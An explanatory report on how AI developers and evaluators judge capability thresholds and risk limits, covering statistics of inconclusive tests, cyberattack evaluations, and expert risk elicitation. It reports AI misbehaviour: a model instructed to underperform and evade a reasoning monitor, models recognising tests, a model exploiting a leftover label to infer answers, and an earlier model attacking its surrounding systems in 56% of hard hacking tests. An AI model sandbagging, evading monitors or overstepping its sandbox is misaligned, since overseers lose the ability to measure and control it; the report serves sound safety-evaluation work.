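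## How do AI developers and evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

AI developers commit to adding safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A test can show that the model is above the threshold, show that it is below, or be inconclusive. Small tests are often inconclusive, so how the developer handles that result matters a great deal.

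### Above, below or neither

Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of completing some dangerous task, and testers give a model ten attempts. They conclude that the model has crossed the threshold if the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success probability is above 50%, which requires at least nine successes. They conclude that it hasn't if the upper bound is below 50%, which requires no more than one success. Two to eight successes are inconclusive.

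A model that succeeds 30% of the time is well below this threshold, and one that succeeds 70% of the time is well above it, but ten attempts are inconclusive about 85% of the time for either model. With 100 attempts, testers would reach the right verdict on either model more than 99% of the time, but the result for a model that succeeds 45% of the time would still be inconclusive about three-quarters of the time.

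The developer therefore needs a default for inconclusive results. If it treats them as crossings, it in effect compares the upper bound with the threshold, and after ten attempts it will put unnecessary safeguards on the 30% model about 85% of the time. If it treats them as non-crossings, it in effect compares the lower bound with the threshold, and it will release the 70% model without the safeguards just as often. A mean or median test with a uniform prior is between these two in strictness, and counts five or more successes as a crossing.

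The default also affects how much testing the developer wants to do. A developer that must show its model is below the threshold gains from running more tests, as a reactor owner does under the 95/95 rule, but one that needs safeguards only once someone shows the model is above the threshold does better by testing very little. This is a good reason to count inconclusive results as crossings when the possible harm is severe, though unnecessary safeguards also do harm, for example by blocking people who use a model to defend their own networks.

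### How OpenAI handled an inconclusive result

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

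OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level. It treated this inconclusive result much like a crossed threshold, pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and starting to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the first browser attack took 29 hours and worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt it to the official release.

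The August statement was about the upper end of what Astra might be able to do, and the September statement was about the lower end. OpenAI didn't derive either from a calculated bound, and probably couldn't have, because the threshold doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how often an attack has to work.

Outside testers at the security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of their 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never broke into a fully hardened target. These failures are consistent with OpenAI's verdict, because one working attack shows that an attack is possible even if others fail. Whether success against one browser and one operating system counts as "many" systems is a matter of judgement. The answer mattered less because OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August.

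### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours to complete. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10, according to TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*.

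The exact 95% interval for the success probability runs from 7% to 65% after 3 successes in 10, and from 26% to 88% after 6. Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model is above or below a 50% threshold. The results also don't clearly show that the later version is better. If the two versions were equally capable and the nine successes were split between them by chance, the later one would have six or more about 18% of the time.

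AISI also reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Three attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If the threshold were set on the average number of steps, this model would get the same result as one that always stopped at step 22 and never took over the network.

AISI shades the area between the worst and best runs on its graph. The shading shows how much the runs varied, but it isn't a confidence interval. As testers add runs, the gap between the worst and best can only grow, while the uncertainty about the average shrinks.

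Failures can be hard to interpret too. Mythos Preview didn't complete AISI's second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, but AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the later version completed this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

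### What a model "can do" when an attacker can retry

If a threshold requires only that a model can complete an attack, one genuine success shows that the model has crossed it. If the threshold requires the model to do so reliably, 3 successes in 10 attempts aren't enough to tell whether the model has crossed it. For someone deciding on safeguards, a more useful measure is how likely an attacker is to succeed within the number of attempts they can make. The table assumes that the attempts are independent.

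| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 7% | 52% | 42 |
| 26% | 95% | 10 |
| 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 65% | Almost 100% | 3 |

The third row is especially relevant to a model that fails every time. After no successes in 10 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 26%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 10 attempts, so 10 straight failures can't rule out that risk.

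To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, testers need about 58 failed runs for each attempt the attacker can make. The same calculation gives the 59 simulations in the reactor rule. For an attacker who can make 100 attempts, testers would need about 5,840 failed runs, which is infeasible if each run simulates 20 hours of expert work.

Retrying isn't always easy, though. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack, so the chance of success on the first attempt would matter most. The best of several attempts is a better guide when someone is looking for flaws in a copy of a browser on their own computer, because they can retry as often as their budget allows.

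OpenAI reports that in Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 6 of 10 and 27%. Astra would be above an 80% threshold on the first measure and below it on the second. The first measure (a form of pass@k) rises with the number of attempts, so a threshold based on it also needs a fixed number of attempts.

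AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so the intervals above don't apply to an attacker who can use more tokens.

### What developers compare with their thresholds

OpenAI sets numerical "indicative thresholds" for its biology tests. Anthropic relies more on overall assessments. One exception is its threshold for AI research, which is a sustained doubling of the company's own rate of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi compares an estimate by METR with this threshold and cites Anthropic's trials of how much Claude Mythos 5.2 helps with biology and chemistry.

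| Threshold | Statistic compared | Amount of testing | Result | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: virology problems, 31% | Average score | 322 questions | 56% (63% if refusals count as correct) | Using the 80th-percentile expert as the mark |
| OpenAI: published lab protocols, 54% | Average score | 108 questions | 41% (45%) | Using the 80th-percentile expert as the mark |
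| OpenAI: hands-on lab knowledge, 80% | Average score | 60 questions | 63% (90%) | How to count refusals |
| OpenAI: predicting protein function, 0.60 | Average fit over three datasets, for the better of two model versions | About half of 411 mutations | 0.40 | Staff and 14 outside experts informed the mark |
| Anthropic: novel biological or chemical weapons, no number | Experts' grades of written plans | 16 participants in each of two trials | No plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The whole verdict |
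| Anthropic: AI research, twofold acceleration | Estimated acceleration | No repeated runs | About 1.9 times, perhaps up to 3 | The estimate and the verdict |

The first three marks help OpenAI decide whether a model is at its High level in biology, where it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The protein test is one of four tests for the Critical level, which concerns helping experts create new threats. OpenAI's text gives all these scores without intervals, although it gives 95% intervals for some of its other safety tests.

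An interval would make the result on published protocols look very close. Astra scored 45% with refusals counted as correct. If the 108 questions are a random sample of such questions, the 95% upper bound on that score is 53.7%, just below the mark of 54%. But this bound leaves out the uncertainty in the mark itself, which OpenAI estimated by testing 19 scientists and taking the 80th percentile of their scores. With so few people, a 95% interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the eighth-best score to the best.

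Whether Astra scores above the 80% mark on the hands-on test depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and refused about 27%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper figure, which is 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own tests of Astra, leaves out refused questions, which would give 86% here. If refusals count as wrong, the score is 63%, below the mark. Counting them as correct seems right for ruling out an ability, since someone who got around the refusals might get correct answers.

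Astra was above the mark on three of the four tests for the High level and below it on all four tests for the Critical level. OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution, though it says laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. The rule for combining tests matters as much as the statistic used in each one. A clear failure on any one test is enough to rule out the danger if a model needs every tested skill to be dangerous, but not if other skills could make up for the missing one.

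Anthropic's weapons threshold leaves even more to judgement. The company's trials covered bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. In the bacteriophage trial, 13 of 16 participants (81%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 96%) said they couldn't have done the task within 16 hours without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises giving such trials enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects. But a larger trial wouldn't have settled whether the model crossed the threshold, because there is no set share that counts as crossing it. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear which results would have put it above.

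Rewording a threshold can also move it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes how Anthropic replaced wording about helping teams backed by experts with wording about a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new wording seems to demand more, so a model with the same test results might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

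Anthropic sometimes judges a model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, concludes that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable one. This method saves work and is sound if the first verdict was, but all the uncertainty in that verdict carries over to the new one. It could also miss gradual change. If testers can't detect differences of less than 3 percentage points, five models in a row could each look no better than the last, even though the fifth was nearly 15 points better than the one originally assessed.

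### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, hadn't crossed its twofold threshold. thezvi argues that Anthropic couldn't say this with confidence after METR's report.

Suppose that 1.9 is the median of a lognormal distribution and 3 is its 95th percentile. The mean is then 1.97, so both the median and the mean are just below the threshold of 2. But there is a 43% chance that the true figure is above 2, which is far too high to rule out a crossing. If 3 is only the 90th percentile, the mean rises to 2.02, which is over the threshold. "Potentially up to 3" could mean either percentile, so it doesn't settle whether the mean is over the threshold.

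Anthropic can partly defend itself by pointing out that METR's estimate was for a different internal model. thezvi replies that the two models are reasonably close in ability, and that METR had tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. The difference between models could easily change the estimate by a few hundredths, which could put Mythos 5.2 on either side of the threshold. But it doesn't seem large enough to justify confidence that the true figure is below 2 when the estimate is 1.9.

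The decision also depends on whether "acceleration" means faster staff work or faster overall progress. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, the company had found that AI made its staff about four times as productive, but didn't take this to mean that progress was four times as fast. If half of a project's time is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments to run, making the staff work four times as fast cuts the total time to 62.5%, so the project goes only 1.6 times as fast. According to the same summary, some early claims of large gains from AI didn't hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

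The evidence behind such verdicts is too varied to combine in a simple formula. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, drew on test results, METR staff's general impressions of a released model, and unpublished results from Anthropic's monitoring of its own research. Reviewers could still each state a probability that the true acceleration is above 2, as the experts who assessed American reactors for NUREG-1150 did for questions with just as little data. Readers could then see whether a verdict of "not crossed" had a 45% or a 5% chance of being wrong.

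Anthropic had rated the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through their own misbehaviour as "very low". In September 2026, it raised that rating to "low". The reason it gave was greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Greater uncertainty alone needn't change a median, so Anthropic seems to have used something closer to a mean or an upper percentile.

### Safety margins

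A developer can also set a threshold that a model will reach before the dangerous one. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would design "early warning evaluations" to leave an adequate safety buffer before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a dangerous threshold. The buffer was meant to cover the gap between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind gave these tests an "alert threshold" in a later version of its framework. In April 2026, it announced in an update to an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025) that it had added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a model at a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before it reaches a critical level.

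A fixed margin like this works differently from a computed bound. Suppose a model is considered dangerous at a 50% success probability and the alert threshold is 30%.

| Result | 95% upper bound | Verdict with a fixed margin (alert at 30%) | Verdict with the bound (compared with 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 51% | No alert | Not ruled out |
| 350 of 1,000 | 37% | Alert | Ruled out |

In the first case, the margin is falsely reassuring because it doesn't account for how small the test was. In the second, the model is clearly below the dangerous level today, but the alert may still be justified if the next round of tests is months away. Unlike the bound, the margin can allow for improvement between tests and for weaknesses in the tests.

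It makes sense to use both, by comparing the upper bound with the alert threshold. Two successes in 10 attempts would then trigger an alert, and a model that succeeds 20% of the time would need a longer test to avoid one. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, for example, the upper bound is about 28%.

Developers also have to keep the margin up to date, because one that was large enough when they set it may be too small a year later. According to TokenFeed, AISI had estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, but in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A developer that tests every six months would need to allow for growth by a factor of about 1.7 at the older rate and 2.4 at the newer one.

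### A target for safe behaviour

A developer can also set a limit on how often a model behaves badly, for example by obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so 0.21% succeeded. That average success rate would meet a limit of 0.5%. A tester could show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within that limit by running 598 attacks if none succeeded, or more if a few did.

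But an average over attacks may matter little to someone facing a persistent attacker. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and an 88% chance in 1,000. The average would also be 0.21% if 0.21% of attacks always worked and the rest never did. Repeating a failed attack would then be useless, but anyone who found a working one could use it against every user.

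OpenAI reports a stricter measure for one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. This is pass^k, where k is the number of attacks the model must resist, so a target would have to state k as well as the success rate.

Whoever sets the target also has to specify which prompts it covers. OpenAI builds one set of safety tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A model could violate the rules in 5% of those cases but in a far smaller share of everyday conversations, so it could fail a 1% limit on the tests and still meet that limit in ordinary use.

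OpenAI also tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. If there were 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. That is far below 56%, but might still be too high for a model that runs millions of tasks.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

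Many evaluators would say that sampling error is a smaller problem than several others, which a confidence interval doesn't account for. A model may do badly because testers didn't get the best out of it (poor elicitation), or well because it saw the answers in training (contamination). It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

All three have affected recent tests. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more ability. In one cybersecurity task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. In a biology test, testers had left a label in the software, and some early versions of the model used it to work out that each problem had exactly one right answer.

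A model's awareness that it is being tested may be the most serious problem for ruling out an ability. Anthropic says, in an excerpt quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that this model can often tell tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its risk assessment the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

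OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. With 400 questions, the 95% upper bound on the lower score is about 73%, so a tester who relied on that bound would still underestimate the model by about 12 points. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they show that it can underperform but not that it does so without being told to.

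The objection is strongest for large sets of short questions, where sampling error is only a few percentage points, and much weaker for long simulated attacks. The interval for Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 is 58 points wide, several times the effect of Astra's deliberate underperformance. If sampling error alone prevents testers from ruling out an ability, they can treat the result as inconclusive without knowing how large the other errors are.

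Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. Because of the contamination, OpenAI built a new version of its exploit test with 20 recently disclosed flaws instead of the original 41. For a model that can exploit half of all such flaws, the smaller sample raises the standard error from about 8 percentage points to 11. The change was probably worthwhile, since the original test had stopped being informative once Astra scored 100% on it, but the new score needs a wider interval.

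The errors also bias results in different directions. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so it matters most when testers conclude that a model has an ability. They can check for it by examining how the model succeeded. Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance make a model look less capable, so they matter most when testers rule an ability out. To rule one out, a developer should start from the upper bound and add a margin for both. If the bound is 26% and better elicitation might add 20 points, the developer should compare 46% with the threshold. Nobody can calculate the 20 points from the test results, but stating them separately lets others challenge them.

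## Can an estimated probability of harm from AI be compared with a risk limit?

A capability threshold limits what a model can do, but harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are defended. A regulator could instead limit the estimated risk, as nuclear regulators do. However, the estimate for AI comes largely from expert judgment, and the same judgments can give a probability of 0.1% or 1.1% depending on how the analyst combines them.

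### The proposal to limit risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that AI companies and regulators decide in advance what probability and severity of harm they will accept. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that raises the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

The idea comes from other industries. In the UK, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1e-4 per plant-year (100 per million) and broadly acceptable below 1e-6 (1 per million). Under a rule common in British safety law, an operator whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

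Suppose the estimate is lognormal with a median of 30 per million and an error factor of 10. The mean is then 80 per million and the 95th percentile is 300 per million. The median and mean both fall between the limits, but the 95th percentile is unacceptable. If the error factor is 30 and the median is unchanged, the mean is unacceptable too.

Koessler and colleagues don't say whether to compare the mean, the median or a percentile of the estimated probability with the limit. They build caution into the limit by recommending a lower one where missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm. A regulator who lowers the limit for this reason and then compares it with the estimate's 95th percentile allows for the same uncertainty twice.

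A limit can also be stricter for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for accidents that kill 10 × N people is 1e-5/N² a year, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. A limit on the mean number of deaths couldn't enforce this. An accident that kills 10 people at 1e-5 a year and one that kills 100 at 1e-6 a year have the same mean number of deaths, but the second is at ten times the Dutch limit.

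Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommended using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that companies' thresholds are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

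Jackson and colleagues describe California's law as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies a severity but no probability, so the law does not yet provide a limit to compare an estimated probability with.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to naming a statistic. It gives the example of claiming with 90% confidence that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which would support restricting a model. To clear a model, a developer would need to show with 90% confidence that the expected damage is below the limit, which is a test on the 90th percentile. But *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, suggests defining limits by expected harm, which points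 to the mean.

### From experts' estimates to a total risk

The group, based at SaferAI, published both papers in December 2025. The first explains the method and the second applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is a ransomware attack on a small business, in which criminals encrypt the company's files and demand payment.

The analysts start by specifying the attacker, the target and the type of attack. They express the yearly damage as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The success probability is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each step, because the attacker has to complete them all.

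They first estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from incident data, and ask an outside expert to review the figures. To test this review, they gave one expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had changed. The expert objected to all three. This is only mildly reassuring, because the expert knew that some figures might be false, and said only that figures built around 85%, instead of the original 50%, were "probably a little high".

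A panel of experts then estimates how AI would change each factor. The analysts name a benchmark task and ask what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could do that task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. For the ransomware scenario, each expert makes 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of AI ability). The experts discuss their answers and then estimate everything again.

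The analysts treat the best guess as the most likely value, or mode. They do this because people asked for a central figure tend to give the mode, and give it more accurately than a mean. Using the mode and the range, they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies between two fixed ends. For a probability, the ends are 0 and 1. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, the analysts also fit a lowest value *a* and a highest value *b*. If *m* is the most likely value, then

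mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

With a lowest value of 100, a most likely value of 200 and a highest value of 1,500, the mean is 400, twice the most likely value.

Finally, a computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results form an uncertainty distribution for the yearly damage.

### Three steps in series

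Analysts can't get the total probability of success by multiplying the most likely values for each step. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert's distribution for each step's probability of success is Beta(2, 10). A Beta(α, β) distribution peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) and has a mean of α/(α + β), so the most likely value is 10% and the mean is 16.7%. Suppose also that the limit on the probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.2%.

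| How the analyst combines the three steps | Result | Meets the limit of 0.002? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the most likely values | 0.001 | Yes |
| Multiplies the means, as if the three probabilities were independent | 0.0046 | No |
| Takes the mean when one unknown probability governs all three steps | 0.011 | No |

The last figure is the average of p³, which for this distribution is (2 × 3 × 4)/(12 × 13 × 14). It exceeds the cube of the mean because p is uncertain and all three factors share the same value. For the same reason, two identical pumps fail together more often than you would calculate from the point estimate.

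The only result that passes has no useful meaning. If one unknown governs all three steps, the expert's distribution gives a 70% chance that the true figure is above 0.001. The passing result isn't the most likely value of the total either, because the distribution of p³ peaks at zero.

The median is about 0.0026 if the steps are independent and 0.0032 if they share one unknown, so it fails too. The 95th percentiles are about 0.016 and 0.048, respectively. With a limit of 0.004, the median would pass and the mean would fail under either assumption.

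The third calculation is right if the expert is mainly unsure about something that affects every step, such as how much the AI system helps attackers. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by asking experts to assume that the attacker has already completed the previous step. Success at one step is evidence that p is high, so the expert in the example should give means of 17% for the first step, 23% for the second and 29% for the third. The product of these is 0.011, compared with 0.0046 if the expert gives 17% for every step. Few people could make these adjustments in their heads, so the method probably captures only part of the effect.

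### Why the simulation uses one expert at a time

Experts also disagree, and an expert who expects AI to help a great deal with one step often expects the same of the others. Suppose one expert puts each of the three steps at 5% and another puts each at 30%. If the computer takes all three values from the same expert in each draw, their product averages 0.0136. If it picks an expert separately for each step, the average falls to 0.0054, because many of the draws mix the two experts' figures and so describe an attack that neither expert believes in.

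This conflicts with a safeguard that Koessler and colleagues suggest against companies producing artificially low estimates, which is to ask different assessors about different steps so that nobody can manipulate the total. But if each assessor covers only one step, the analyst can't tell whether an assessor who gave a low figure for the first step would also have given a low one for the second. The total would then tend to be too low even if every assessor were honest. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the assessors itself and having each one estimate every step.

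### What the experts estimated

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they estimated only the small-business ransomware scenario. The published chart shows the ratio of mean damage when attackers have AI to mean damage when they don't, along with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For the human experts, the mean is above the 75th percentile.

So at least three-quarters of the distribution lies below its mean. In a lognormal distribution, this happens when the error factor is above about 9. If the limit were between the 75th percentile and the mean, the estimate would pass when tested by its median or 75th percentile but fail when tested by its mean.

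The result also depended on whether people or a language model made the estimates. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of security specialist. On average, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times the model's. By comparison, the mean of a lognormal estimate with an error factor of 10 is only 2.7 times its median.

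The other eight scenarios rely on the simulated experts alone. AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two (ransomware against large companies and state espionage). These two estimates fell partly because the simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead or slow down attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than those for attackers without AI, which lowered the mean further.

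The human experts weren't always well calibrated either. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wide range, but the correlation between range width and distance from the group average was 0.38 on average, and only 0.08 for one expert. Another expert seems to have ignored the figure for attackers without AI and gave an estimate a third as large.

The fitted curves also give no weight to outcomes worse than the highest fitted value. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total where extreme losses dominate, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

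### Can nuclear methods work without nuclear data?

A less precise approach might suit such weak evidence better. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted PRA to AI in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and assign the risk to a band. The bands combine severity with likelihood on a ten-level scale. For likelihood, the suggested formula is

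P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Probability bands avoid false precision, but the assessor still needs a statistic to choose a band. If each band covers a factor of ten, the three-step attack falls in the band from 0.001 to 0.01 with independent means, and in the band from 0.01 to 0.1 with a shared unknown.

Jackson and colleagues also set out several objections to applying PRA to AI. One is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system might cause harm, whereas nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nuclear analysts leave things out too, but regulators have a procedure for deciding whether a known omission matters. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios come from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker, target and method. Within each scenario, the model does not account for attack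 routes that nobody has described.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figure for total risk to compare with what society will tolerate. A narrower estimate could instead be compared with a narrower limit. According to Koessler and colleagues, US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 per million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million for all three. The nine cyber scenarios could likewise be given a share of an overall limit. But someone would have to estimate what share of the total risk they represent, which is hard when the rest is unknown.

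A second objection is the lack of an accident record. Nuclear analysts can at least count the failures of pumps and generators. Cyberattackers don't publish their failed attempts, and reports of successful attacks seldom record whether AI helped. Jackson and colleagues add that as more attackers use AI, it will become harder to estimate what they could do without it.

This objection is weaker for common crimes than for rare catastrophes. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in ransomware damage and none appears, that is evidence against the model, and we could have it within a year or two. It wouldn't be conclusive, because defences change at the same time. For biological attacks, there may be nothing to check the estimate against until one happens.

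The shortage of data also makes it harder to justify treating the factors as independent. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and most current models assume that none are. One error can also affect many scenarios. All nine cyber models rely on two benchmarks, so if testers fail to bring out a system's full ability, every estimate that depends on those scores could be too low.

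### Which of the experts' figures should face the limit?

Expert disagreement may be the hardest of these problems, because it can determine whether an estimate meets the limit even when everyone agrees on the method. Suppose nine experts estimate the probability of a harm that has a limit of 0.002. Seven say 0.001, one says 0.003 and one says 0.02. The median is 0.001, which is within the limit, but the mean is 0.0033, which exceeds it. Without the last expert, the mean would have been 0.00125, which is within the limit.

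The median is appealing here because one eccentric expert can't change it much, and neither can a company that leaves one critic off the panel. Murray and colleagues use medians when they show the panel its first estimates, so that outliers don't distort the discussion. For the final result they use the full mixture of the experts' distributions, which keeps the outliers. This seems right, because the expert who says 0.02 may have noticed something the others missed.

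A high percentile of the mixture depends on the size of the panel. With nine equally weighted experts, each has 11% of the weight. If one expert's whole distribution is above everyone else's, the 95th percentile of the mixture is the 55th percentile of that expert's distribution, so the most pessimistic expert effectively decides the verdict. With 25 experts, a lone pessimist has only 4% of the weight, and the 95th percentile no longer depends on how high that expert's estimates are. A regulator could therefore turn a failure into a pass by adding experts who agree with the majority.

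For a limit on expected harm, the mean of the experts' estimates is a better choice than the median or a percentile. It gives every expert some influence, and it responds to how high the highest estimates are. But one careless answer can raise it a great deal, and nobody can use past accidents to tell a careless answer from a perceptive one. The analyst should therefore recalculate the mean without each expert in turn. If leaving out one expert changes whether the limit is met, the regulator should examine that expert's reasons before accepting or dismissing the estimate.

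A company doesn't have to treat a mean above the limit as an automatic ban. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk limit could oblige the company to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. Further tests would suit the example of the nine experts, because they could look for whatever worries the expert who estimated 0.02.
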